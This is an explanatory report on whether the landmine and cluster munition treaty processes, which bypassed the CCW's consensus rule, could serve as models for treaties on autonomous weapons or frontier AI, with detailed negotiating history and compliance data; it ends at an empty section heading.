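# Can the landmine and cluster munition treaty processes be repeated for AI?

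## What does it mean to repeat the Ottawa or Oslo process?

In the Ottawa and Oslo Processes, groups of willing states negotiated treaties outside the standing disarmament bodies in Geneva. Canada led the Ottawa Process of 1996 to 1997, which ended in the Mine Ban Treaty, a ban on anti-personnel mines. Norway began the Oslo Process of 2007 to 2008, which ended in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These states had given up on getting a ban from a forum where any one member could block a decision, so they wrote their treaties without the objectors. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

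Two groups now want to do something similar for AI, but they have different goals. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign organizations, wants a treaty on weapons that pick their own targets. Some advocates of limits on the most capable general AI systems also look to coalitions of willing states, because they doubt that all the leading AI powers will agree to anything soon. Whether the Ottawa or Oslo process can be repeated may depend on which of these goals is meant.

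### Mines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", so the victim sets it off. Once soldiers have laid it, nobody chooses whom it hits. A farmer can trigger it as easily as an enemy patrol can, and it can still explode after a peace agreement.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters small explosives over a wide area, which endangers civilians during the attack. (The convention covers explosive submunitions lighter than 20 kilograms.) The explosives are meant to go off on landing, but some fail to and lie in fields and gardens until somebody ploughs over one or a child picks one up. Much of the harm from both mines and these duds comes after the fighting, when there is no longer any military purpose to weigh against it.

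International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already restricted landmines and cluster munitions to a degree. Those who fight must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. IHL also forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but most of its duties concern how people use a weapon. An army that lays mines in a fenced and guarded strip along a border may well comply with all of them. The two treaties went further than existing law by banning whole categories of weapon, even for careful users.

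### The CCW and its consensus rule

The most important forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It consists of a framework convention with general provisions and a set of protocols, each with the rules for one kind of weapon. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose a new protocol. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them, so nothing in the forum's design prevents it from acting early.

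The CCW also restricts mines but does not ban them all. Its amended mines protocol forbids anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and it confines mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves to fenced, monitored and marked areas. Parties to the protocol may still use other mines, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, stockpile, produce or transfer any anti-personnel mine.

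CCW parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* put the number of parties at 128 in September 2026. That month, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 70 of them in favour of negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. In a vote, those 70 would be a simple majority of the membership but 16 short of two thirds. Under consensus, a single objection would block the proposal despite their support.

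A case from November 2026 shows how the rule can affect a single word. CCW parties were settling the mandate for their next two years of talks on autonomous weapons, and some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's president, the participants agreed on "develop" instead.

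A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state that dislikes a new protocol can stay out even without a consensus rule. By UNODA's count of July 2023, 106 of the CCW's 126 parties had accepted the amended mines protocol and 97 the protocol on explosive remnants. Consensus also lets a state stop the others from adopting a protocol in that forum. The states that left for Ottawa and Oslo took that power away from the objectors, who remained free not to join. The Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body with 65 members, also works by consensus, so moving an issue there from the CCW would not have helped.

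### Autonomous weapons systems

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Typically, an operator switches the system on and gives it a target profile, such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a particular radar. Software then compares sensor data with the profile, and the weapon fires if they match. The operator has decided that this kind of target may be attacked, but may not know which object the weapon will strike, or when and where. Anews, a Turkish news channel, adds that a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person decides to fire, and that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI.

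Official definitions follow the same pattern but differ in their details. US military policy, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), classifies weapons largely by the operator's role rather than by the sophistication of the technology. A weapon with a human "in the loop" engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can engage by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", it selects and engages targets without further intervention. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has discussed the subject since 2017 and worked for years without an agreed description. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without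 an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous under this description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The text that the group adopted in September 2026 keeps the three verbs, judging by the wording in a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

Sources disagree about how many weapons these definitions cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the Phalanx gun, the Patriot missile system and Harpy-type loitering munitions can all, in certain set circumstances, pick a target and fire on it without anyone approving the individual shot. Some of these have been in service for decades. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions. A ship's crew can watch a Phalanx gun and switch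 it off, and anyone who puts such supervised weapons in a separate category will count far fewer autonomous ones.

Some definitions of autonomous weapons could arguably include landmines. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input", and a landmine's pressure fuse is a very crude sensor. US policy avoids the problem by excluding mines by name.

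Because autonomy is a matter of degree, much of the debate concerns how much human involvement to require. Campaigners ask for meaningful human control, by which they mean that people understand and influence a weapon enough to answer for each attack. The GGE draft uses the looser phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and adds practical measures, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service stresses does not mean manual control of the weapon. States that signed up to different phrases could fight quite differently.

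### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a landmine from 1997, which is still a landmine, a frontier system from two years ago has usually dropped out of the category, though it still exists and is useful. A treaty would therefore need a threshold, perhaps based on computing power or tested abilities, and its parties would have to keep revising it.

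The more important difference is in what a treaty would regulate. Autonomy in the sense above is a function inside a weapon. Armed forces order the weapon, a ministry pays for it, and IHL already governs its use. A frontier model is a general technology that can draft a contract, write software and help an attacker break into a network, so a ban on "use" like the Mine Ban Treaty's would make little sense. Most proposals would have to regulate how developers train, test and release the system. Nearly all of that happens outside armed conflict, where IHL does not apply and the CCW has no mandate.

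AI also differs from these weapons in who builds it. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop frontier systems and sell them to everybody else. A treaty binds states, so each party would have to pass domestic laws that bind companies, and a party with no such company on its territory would have little to legislate. A government that renounces a weapon can carry out its promise more directly, by telling its own army not to buy or use it.

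Autonomous weapons and frontier AI overlap as subjects. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that assigns targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to strike is made in that software rather than in the weapon that carries it out. If that is right, a general AI model could become part of an autonomous weapon once an army connects it to targeting. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover the model only in that role and would not restrict its training or civilian uses. A strict limit on frontier training, in turn, would not restrict a cheap drone with a simple image classifier.

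### Three tests of repetition

"Repeating Ottawa" can mean anything from holding a conference in a friendly capital to changing how wars are fought. Three separate questions make the phrase more exact:

1. Can willing states start negotiations outside the blocked body?
2. Can they finish a treaty with real prohibitions?
3. Does the treaty change what states do, including states that have not joined it?

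Starting such a process requires a government to host and pay for the talks, a core group of states to draft a text and recruit others, and a mandate to write a treaty under rules that don't let any single state block it. Ottawa and Oslo were standalone processes, outside any existing UN body. Negotiations under the UN General Assembly would not be standalone, but they would still qualify because the Assembly can decide by vote, which deprives objectors of their veto. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots has named the Assembly as a possible forum. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the CCW for states to leave, so the question is whether willing states can open talks that the leading AI powers cannot block.

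The word "real" in the second question needs a standard. The dispute over autonomous weapons suggests a good one, which is whether a state that already obeys IHL would have to give anything up. The GGE draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL. Using such weapons is already unlawful, so the clause may clarify the law and make it easier to invoke, but a state that obeys IHL gives up nothing by accepting it. Russia would be content with roughly this much. In the machine-made transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the Russian delegate sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions and wants states to choose their own forms of human control.

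The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, goes further. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase taken almost word for word from the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of a mine. The ICRC would also allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and then returns to its ordinary route. The bus is a lawful target while the troops are aboard, but an autonomous weapon still searching for it afterwards would hit civilians. A tank presents much less of this risk.

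Both ICRC rules would forbid some attacks that a commander might otherwise defend as lawful, which is a reasonable test of a real prohibition. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a rule that stops a developer from training or releasing a system it otherwise would have, so a promise to develop AI responsibly would not qualify.

The third question is the hardest to answer because the number of parties is weak evidence. A state that never owned cluster munitions can join the convention without changing anything on any battlefield. Better evidence would be destroyed stockpiles, closed production lines, refused exports, and above all restraint by armed forces that had the weapon and a reason to use it. The treaty doesn't legally bind non-parties, so it has to influence them in some other way. Advocates most often cite stigma, meaning disapproval strong enough to make a weapon politically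 damaging to use even for a government that has signed nothing. Restraint may also have causes unrelated to the treaty. An army sometimes drops a weapon because it has found a better one, and a treaty's supporters will be tempted to take the credit.

A case can pass the first two tests and fail the third, as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons nearly does. In 2017 a majority of states negotiated it at the United Nations, outside the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament, and its prohibitions are about as complete as a treaty can make them. Its supporters say that the treaty is young and that stigma works slowly, which may be true, but so far no nuclear-armed state has joined it or disarmed.

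## How did willing states leave the consensus forum and finish a treaty?

The Ottawa process took 14 months from its first conference to the signing ceremony, and the Oslo process took 15 months from its first conference to an agreed text. Both began just after a CCW review conference had failed to ban the weapon in question, and Oslo's organizers reused much of Ottawa's method.

The fullest account is Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute. It draws on more than 90 interviews and on what Borrie saw as a relative insider. Norway, which launched the Oslo Process, paid for the research. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) compares the two processes and recommends them as models for autonomous weapons. Steve Goose, one of the organization's officials, co-chaired the coalition that campaigned against cluster munitions. Borrie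 and Human Rights Watch both admire the method, so their praise of it should count for less than their reports of who made which concessions.

The main meetings were these:

| Meeting | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, October 1996 | Borrie: 50, plus 24 observers; Human Rights Watch: 75 | Canada's challenge to sign a ban by the end of 1997 |
| Brussels, June 1997 | 97 subscribed to the declaration | Commitment to a comprehensive ban |
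| Oslo, September 1997 | Borrie: 85; Human Rights Watch: 120 | Mine Ban Treaty adopted |
| Ottawa, December 1997 | Human Rights Watch: 121 signatures | Treaty opened for signature |
| Oslo, February 2007 | 49 | 46 endorsed the Oslo Declaration |
| Lima, May 2007 | 68 | Discussion of a first text |
| Vienna, December 2007 | 138 registered | Fewer openings for exemptions |
| Wellington, February 2008 | 122 or 124 | Draft convention sent on to Dublin |
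| Dublin, May 2008 | 107 | Convention on Cluster Munitions adopted |

The two counts for the first Ottawa conference nearly agree once observers are included. The counts for the 1997 negotiations differ by 35, probably also because of observers, since states that had not committed to a ban could attend without full rights. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) explains that the organizers later corrected the first Dublin count from 111 to 107.

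### Ottawa, 1996 to 1997

By the mid-1990s, a ban on anti-personnel mines had serious support. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly called, without a vote, for the eventual elimination of landmines. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban anti-personnel mines by law. The CCW parties began reviewing their mines protocol in September 1995 and finished in May 1996.

Even the amended protocol's restrictions were weak. A state could wait nine years before fully complying with the bans on undetectable mines and on some mines scattered from a distance. It could also leave a minefield unmarked if enemy action made marking impossible. The ICRC called the result "woefully inadequate".

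By then more than 40 states had publicly supported a total ban, but they had nowhere to negotiate one. The Conference on Disarmament was also bound by consensus and had a long list of other priorities. Eleven states formed a core group: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Their diplomats spent much of 1996 meeting privately with campaigners in Geneva to work out what to do. In October Canada, which had recently changed its own policy on mines, invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa.

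At the close of that conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the participants to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. He offered to host the ceremony in December, 14 months away. The date mattered because talks in a consensus forum can continue from year to year, and a government that dislikes their direction has good reason to let that happen. With a signing date set, negotiators had to produce a more finished text at each meeting. A government that wanted more time had to ask for it openly, and the others could proceed without that government.

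Austria managed the draft, which was about ten pages long. States discussed the treaty in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels between February and June 1997. In Brussels, 97 of them endorsed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. The formal negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September, chaired by Jacob Selebi of South Africa. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia stayed away.

The United States joined the talks in Oslo, a decision it announced only on 18 August after spending the first half of the year trying to move the issue to the Conference on Disarmament. It wanted to keep its minefields along the border between the two Koreas and to go on using anti-tank mines with explosive anti-handling devices that, as Borrie puts it, in effect functioned as anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch adds that the US delegation sought a right to make reservations that would have delayed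 the treaty's entry into force.

The conference gave the United States an extra day, which senior US politicians and diplomats used to lobby other governments hard. They found little support, so on 18 September the US delegation withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty the same day. The delegation could have blocked the treaty alone in the CCW, but in Oslo a substantive change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority. If all 85 states had voted, the United States would have needed 56 others to vote for its exceptions.

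The refusal kept the United States out of the treaty, but most of its allies still joined. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all accepted the text without the exceptions, although Canada wavered late in the talks under US pressure.

Chance also helped. New governments in London and Paris had overruled officials attached to the old policy. Diana, Princess of Wales, had become the public face of the campaign that January, and she died in a car crash the weekend before the Oslo conference opened. British officials reportedly complained that fear of the press kept them from bargaining properly. For years afterwards, some diplomats in Geneva dismissed Ottawa as a one-off that only her death had made possible. The cluster munition treaty is the best evidence against that view, because its supporters got a similar result without her.

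### Norway starts a second process

In July and August 2006, Israel used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon. At the CCW's next review conference that November, Sweden presented a declaration on behalf of 25 states, less than a quarter of the CCW's membership. They wanted an agreement to ban all use of cluster munitions within concentrations of civilians, and to ban outright any types that posed serious humanitarian hazards, for instance because they were unreliable or inaccurate. After talks with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, Britain instead proposed one more meeting of experts on how existing law applied. The conference agreed to Britain's proposal, and Mexico formally dissociated itself from the outcome.

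Norway had expected this. Its governing coalition had promised in 2005 to take international action on cluster munitions, and its diplomats hoped the Swedish declaration would give them a list of states to invite. As the review conference ended, Foreign Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced a conference in Oslo to start work on a ban. The head of the US delegation said going outside the CCW was "not healthy" for the convention. His British counterpart, who had put the compromise together in less than five days, later said he felt the rug had gone from under him.

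The CCW had finished with mines in 1996 before Ottawa began, but in 2007 both sets of talks on cluster munitions ran side by side. By the end of that year, most CCW members were taking part in the Oslo Process while still attending meetings in Geneva, so "leaving the forum" is a slightly misleading description. Competition from Oslo seems to have changed positions in the CCW, where governments that had refused any mandate to negotiate in 2006 agreed in November 2007 to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, with seven weeks of meetings in 2008. For several US allies, the CCW talks were also a fallback if Oslo went further than they could accept. By April 2008 that fallback looked poor, because Russia and China had not softened their positions and the United States told the CCW that it needed more time to review its own policy.

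### The declaration as the price of entry

Norway hoped that about 30 governments would come to Oslo in February 2007, and 49 did. Several of them owned cluster munitions and had mixed feelings about being there. Norway particularly wanted Britain to come, because other NATO members would find it easier to take part if Britain did. Britain thought it would have more influence by attending than by staying away. The invitation described a parallel track to the CCW, but the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, accepted it in a letter that said Britain did not want a parallel track, with the words "not" and "parallel" underlined in ink.

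The short Oslo Declaration committed its signatories to conclude, by 2008, a binding treaty that would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" and provide for clearance and the care of survivors. It also listed the next conferences. It deliberately did not define which cluster munitions caused unacceptable harm. Germany would have liked a definition based on its national one, while states with no stockpiles wanted to ban anything that resembled a cluster munition. The invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, and the British noticed that the draft declaration omitted "those" and so could cover all cluster munitions. Steffen Kongstad, the Norwegian diplomat in charge, resisted nearly every change.

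Nobody knew until the final morning how many governments would accept. Delegates from NATO countries phoned their capitals. Then Canada announced its support, followed by Italy, Lebanon, Finland and Britain. Only Japan, Poland and Romania did not accept.

A declaration like this helps the organizers by keeping out states that would come only to prevent a treaty, and by getting hesitant governments to promise publicly while the promise is still vague enough for them to accept. After February 2007, Britain or Germany could still dispute which weapons the ban should cover, but could hardly oppose a ban altogether.

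A year later, in Wellington, the organizers asked governments to commit to more. Governments that endorsed the Wellington Declaration accepted a particular draft as the basis for negotiation, along with the rules of procedure for the Dublin conference, and only they could take full part in that conference. Eighty-two governments endorsed the declaration on the day it was issued, and 119 had endorsed it by the end of the first week in Dublin.

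The Ottawa organizers had used the Brussels Declaration in the same way, though perhaps less strictly. According to Human Rights Watch, states that had not signed it could attend the 1997 negotiations only as observers. Yet Borrie records that the United States, which had not joined the declaration, put forward proposals and got an extra day to lobby for them. Either the hosts made an exception for the United States, or observers were allowed to play a substantial part in the negotiations.

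The drawback of entry conditions is that major producers and users may stay out of the treaty. Stephen Mull of the US State Department complained during the Dublin conference that a treaty could not reduce the harm to civilians unless all of them agreed to it. Supporters of the process replied that those governments had already had the chance to agree in the CCW and had not taken it. That justifies going ahead without them, but it does not show that the resulting treaty would reduce the harm.

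### Who wrote the text

A core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru steered the Oslo Process. Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland helped early on but drifted away, and the Swedish and Swiss governments seemed determined to keep their own cluster munitions. Some of the core group's diplomats at first doubted that the Holy See would add much, but they changed their minds when they saw its network of contacts in the developing world.

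The core group hosted the conferences, chaired the sessions and wrote the drafts. Its members disagreed about what the treaty should contain. Austria wanted almost no exemptions, while Norway thought some modern shells with sensors should stay legal. But all the members wanted to reach the Dublin conference with a usable text.

Unusually for arms control, the core group listened to one conference, judged for itself where the balance of opinion lay, and issued a text without bracketed alternatives for the next. The first draft, for Lima, largely followed the Mine Ban Treaty. In normal UN practice, a delegation that dislikes a phrase can add its own alternative in square brackets, which stay until everybody agrees to remove them. Borrie gives an example from the rival talks in the CCW, where Russia led work on a definition of cluster munitions in January 2008. The one-page draft contained 40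 square brackets, which allowed more than 50 different readings.

When a draft treaty puts disputed wording in brackets, a lone objector can keep its wording in the text without persuading anyone, but in a draft without brackets it has to convince the drafters or find enough other states to amend the draft later.

The structure of the definition had a similar effect. Several stockpilers wanted to divide cluster munitions into good and bad types and ban only the bad ones. The core group's text defined cluster munitions broadly, banned them all, and left a space for exclusions in Article 2, paragraph 2(c). A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to show that the weapon did not harm civilians the way other cluster munitions did.

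Britain tried to exempt the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct mechanism that was supposed to prevent duds. At the Vienna conference, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the charity Norwegian People's Aid and a British explosives expert presented a detailed report on it. Using test data from the Norwegian government and surveys from southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the M85 extensively, they concluded that the mechanism did not make the weapon acceptable. Britain and Switzerland continued to defend such submunitions in Wellington, but the case for exempting weapons based on a claimed failure rate never regained credibility.

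Control of the text also caused the worst quarrel of the process. A loose group of about 15 states known as the "like-minded", most of them US allies, arrived in Wellington determined to get their proposals into the draft. Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan and Britain pushed hardest. The chairman, Don MacKay of New Zealand, told them that negotiation would wait until Dublin. British diplomats called their own tactics "shock and recover". The shock so annoyed other delegations that Lebanon led a group representing around 30 developing and affected countries to ask MacKay not to give in.

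He left the draft unchanged and attached a compendium of proposals from 20 countries. The draft went to Dublin as the "basic proposal", with the compendium as "other" proposals. Several of the like-minded states complained about a lack of transparency, and their complaint was fair because seven governments had been deciding how to sum up everyone else's views. The arrangement was tolerable because the full conference could still change the text in Dublin if enough states wanted to.

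### Two thirds of 107

Under its rules, the Dublin conference had to do its best to reach general agreement. If that failed, it could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and the president could put the whole treaty to a vote.

With all 107 states voting, the two-thirds majority needed to adopt the treaty was 72. Blocking it would have taken 36 states, and the like-minded had about 15. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state could have blocked it. On one reading of the rules, changing the basic proposal also required two thirds, so the like-minded would have needed 72 votes for an exemption that most states there disliked.

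No one called a vote in Dublin, just as no one had in Oslo in 1997, but the rule allowing votes still affected what delegations could threaten. Dublin's president, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, opened the conference by promising that "we will adopt a Convention by the end of next week". The chair of a consensus body cannot promise that, because any member can block adoption. By the second week the Irish knew that they would have a treaty with or without Britain. British diplomats could therefore threaten to stay out of the treaty but not to stop the others from adopting it.

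The threat to stay out of the treaty was still serious. The Irish feared that if Britain refused to sign, other American allies with stockpiles would find it harder to join. The voting rule allowed O'Ceallaigh to ignore the like-minded states, but he had reason not to because he wanted a treaty they would join.

It is hard to say how much of the outcome the rule explains. Human Rights Watch gives it a lot of credit, but nobody invoked the rule, so the evidence for its effect is only indirect. The best comparison is with the CCW, where many of the same governments were discussing cluster munitions in the same months and could not agree on how to define them. But Russia, China and the United States were in the CCW talks and not in Dublin, so the two forums differed in their members as well as their rules. The organizers of Oslo had changed both, and either change alone might not have been enough.

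### Campaigners and survivors in the room

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) was the first to call for an international ban on anti-personnel mines and to present the issue as a humanitarian one. Over several years, it had built national campaigns in dozens of countries. Many of its member organizations treated mine victims, so they knew more about the problem than most governments did. In Oslo in 1997, it successfully lobbied for a provision on victim assistance, and it shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

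The Cluster Munition Coalition, founded in 2003, had fewer grassroots campaigns than the landmine campaign and relied more on experts, press work and lobbying particular ministers. One prominent campaigner called it "very top-heavy". This was partly a choice. Cluster munitions had less public appeal than landmines, and British groups had seen a march of more than a million people in London fail to stop the Iraq war in 2003. Norway also wanted a treaty by the end of 2008, which left little time to build a mass movement.

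Campaigners in the Oslo Process could speak in plenary sessions and working groups and comment on draft language, but they could not formally propose text or adopt the treaty. In Wellington, their coalition's experts cross-examined governments on their proposed exemptions, and often knew the weapons at least as well as the officials. Afterwards, some of the "like-minded" states asked Ireland to keep campaigners out of the informal talks in Dublin. Ireland let them in but limited the coalition to four speaking representatives in the negotiating room at a time.

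Survivors had been almost absent from the CCW's talks on cluster munitions. The day before the first Oslo conference, Branislav Kapetanović spoke at a public forum in the city. He had been clearing American submunitions for the Serbian army in 2000 when one exploded, and surgeons amputated his hands and feet to save his life. He later joined the coalition's negotiating team. In Dublin, survivors in wheelchairs and on crutches gathered European ambassadors to argue over the article on victim assistance, and the final text was stronger than its equivalent in the Mine Ban Treaty. Some delegates privately called such lobbying "emotional blackmail". Others found it harder to discuss acceptable failure rates with Kapetanović in the room.

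Governments and campaigners worked together closely enough to draw criticism. Norway funded the ICBL's work on cluster munitions, and a US official, Richard Kidd, accused Norway of paying campaigners to attack other delegations. But the campaigners did not always get their way, and they had the least success on the clause that mattered most to US allies.

### What Dublin refused and what it conceded

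O'Ceallaigh was new to arms control, but he had worked for years on the Northern Ireland peace process and had recently been ambassador in London, so he had some idea of what Britain could accept. Before the conference, his team compiled a dossier of every state's objections, article by article.

Many of the like-minded states wanted a transition period so they could keep using cluster munitions after the ban took effect while they bought replacements. Most other states thought it absurd to declare a weapon unacceptable and then allow its use for some years. By the end of the first week, O'Ceallaigh had concluded that the proposal would fail, and the treaty contains no transition period.

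The owners of newer weapons did better. In Wellington a Norwegian defence scientist, Ove Dullum, had suggested using weight to separate cluster munitions from larger guided submunitions. French officers in the audience saw that this might help them keep a system they valued, and the French and Norwegian governments began private talks. The final exclusion covers only munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must exceed a minimum weight, be able to find and attack a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. Two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, meet all these conditions, but the M85 does not.

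Joint military operations were the last big problem. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, the draft forbade parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibited. America's allies worried that their own courts could prosecute an officer in a joint headquarters who helped plan an operation in which US aircraft dropped cluster bombs, or troops who called for air support without knowing which bomb would arrive. In a paper co-sponsored by eleven other states, Australia argued that the workaround for mines would fail for cluster munitions. Officers had been able to step aside when a decision involved mines because allies rarely used them, but cluster munitions were more likely to come up, often at short notice.

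The United States did not attend the Dublin talks, but the Australian paper made almost the same points as one that Washington had sent to its NATO allies the previous autumn. Norway, itself a NATO member, replied that allied forces already worked together under different legal obligations and could cope with one more difference. Few other NATO members supported Norway. The Norwegians wanted to lead the talks on this issue, but O'Ceallaigh chose the Swiss ambassador, Christine Schraner Burgener. Switzerland was one of the like-minded states, so they could not accuse it of bias against them, but as a neutral country it had little at stake.

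The result was Article 21, on relations with non-parties. It obliges parties to encourage other states to join and to make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. It also allows parties to take part in military operations with non-parties that might use the weapons. A party still may not use cluster munitions, or expressly ask for their use when it alone controls the choice of munition.

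Britain also asked for an explicit right to host states that did what the treaty prohibited, because US bases on British territory, such as Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, probably held American cluster munitions, and Britain was legally responsible for those bases. Many delegations saw this as a way out of the treaty altogether, and O'Ceallaigh's version of the article did not include hosting. Britain accepted that version on the Tuesday evening of the second week.

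By then the British position was shifting on the weapons as well. Former generals had written to *The Times* on the opening day urging the government to give up its remaining stocks, and nearly 80 per cent of respondents in a poll commissioned by campaigners wanted Britain to support a ban. On the Wednesday the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would back a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service, two of which his negotiators had spent months defending.

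Article 21 is the clearest contrast with 1997. The United States came to Oslo that year to ask for exceptions and got none. In 2008 it stayed away, but its allies obtained Article 21, which protected their cooperation with it. The Cluster Munition Coalition called the article the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text" and tried on the Wednesday to have it tightened. Canada refused, and O'Ceallaigh would not reopen the draft because he feared that doing so would undo the whole bargain.

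O'Ceallaigh reopened the text once, because Lebanon would not accept the treaty unless it "strongly" encouraged states that had used cluster munitions in the past to help clear them. Britain had opposed the word. O'Ceallaigh asked the British delegation to give way, and London agreed within two minutes. Zambia then announced that the African states would accept the package but would reconsider if anyone else started changing it. After several other delegations endorsed the package, O'Ceallaigh inserted "strongly" as a "correction". Nobody objected, and on Friday 30 May the conference adopted the convention by acclamation.

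## Did the treaties work without the great powers, and do they still hold?

The two treaties achieved most of what their drafters wanted among the states that joined. Those states destroyed tens of millions of mines and more than a million cluster munitions. The treaties' effect on other states is smaller and much harder to prove. Since March 2025, five NATO members near Russia have left the mine treaty, and one of them, Lithuania, has also left the cluster munition treaty.

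Most of the data come from *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*, annual reports by the campaigns that pushed for the treaties. Their researchers want the treaties to succeed, but they still name the parties that break them.

### What the parties gave up

By late 2025, 94 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Only Greece, which missed its 2008 deadline, and Ukraine, which missed its 2010 deadline, still had stocks they were required to destroy.

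The parties to the cluster munition treaty have no declared stocks left to destroy. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest *Cluster Munition Monitor*, reports that 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, which held 179 million submunitions. Six parties keep small numbers for research and training, and Germany keeps the most, with 50.

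Production has stopped almost entirely among the parties. UN News (2025) reported that 18 countries had given up making cluster munitions and that all of them except Argentina had joined the convention. Another 18 still make them or reserve the right to, and none of those is a party. At least 15 countries once supplied cluster munitions to at least 60 others. Since the convention entered into force in August 2010, no party is known to have supplied any except for purposes the convention allows.

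Parties have also kept the ban on use. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) found no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. Someone did use cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026, and Mali is a party to the convention, but the Monitor's researchers could not establish who was responsible.

In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, using Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. This may become a harder case for the cluster munition treaty, because Bulgaria is a party and has promised never to transfer these weapons. If the shipment goes ahead, the Bulgarian government will have to explain how a Bulgarian company can help deliver them.

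The record on mines is worse, even leaving Ukraine aside. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies. Both countries are parties to the mine ban treaty. Non-state armed groups used mines in ten member states between mid-2024 and October 2025. A treaty between governments can bind such groups only through domestic law, and by ICBL-CMC's count more than 50 parties have not passed adequate laws to enforce the ban.

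Clearance has gone slowly. The Monitor (2025), the campaigns' research project, counts 31 parties that have cleared all their known minefields since 1999. Only five of them finished after 2014, when the parties set a goal of completing the work by 2025. In 2024 parties released 1,115 square kilometres of suspected land, but about 80 per cent of that came from non-technical survey, in which teams collect records and local testimony to establish whether the land is mined. This can return fields to farmers, but it removes no mines. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the total area released fell in 2025. A separate study, described in MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), put the land cleared in 2025 at 163 square kilometres and the anti-personnel mines destroyed at 115,000.

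Parties to the cluster munition treaty released 114 square kilometres of land in 2025, 15 per cent more than the year before. But none completed clearance that year, and only Bosnia and Herzegovina had done so since 2021.

### Why the casualty totals mislead

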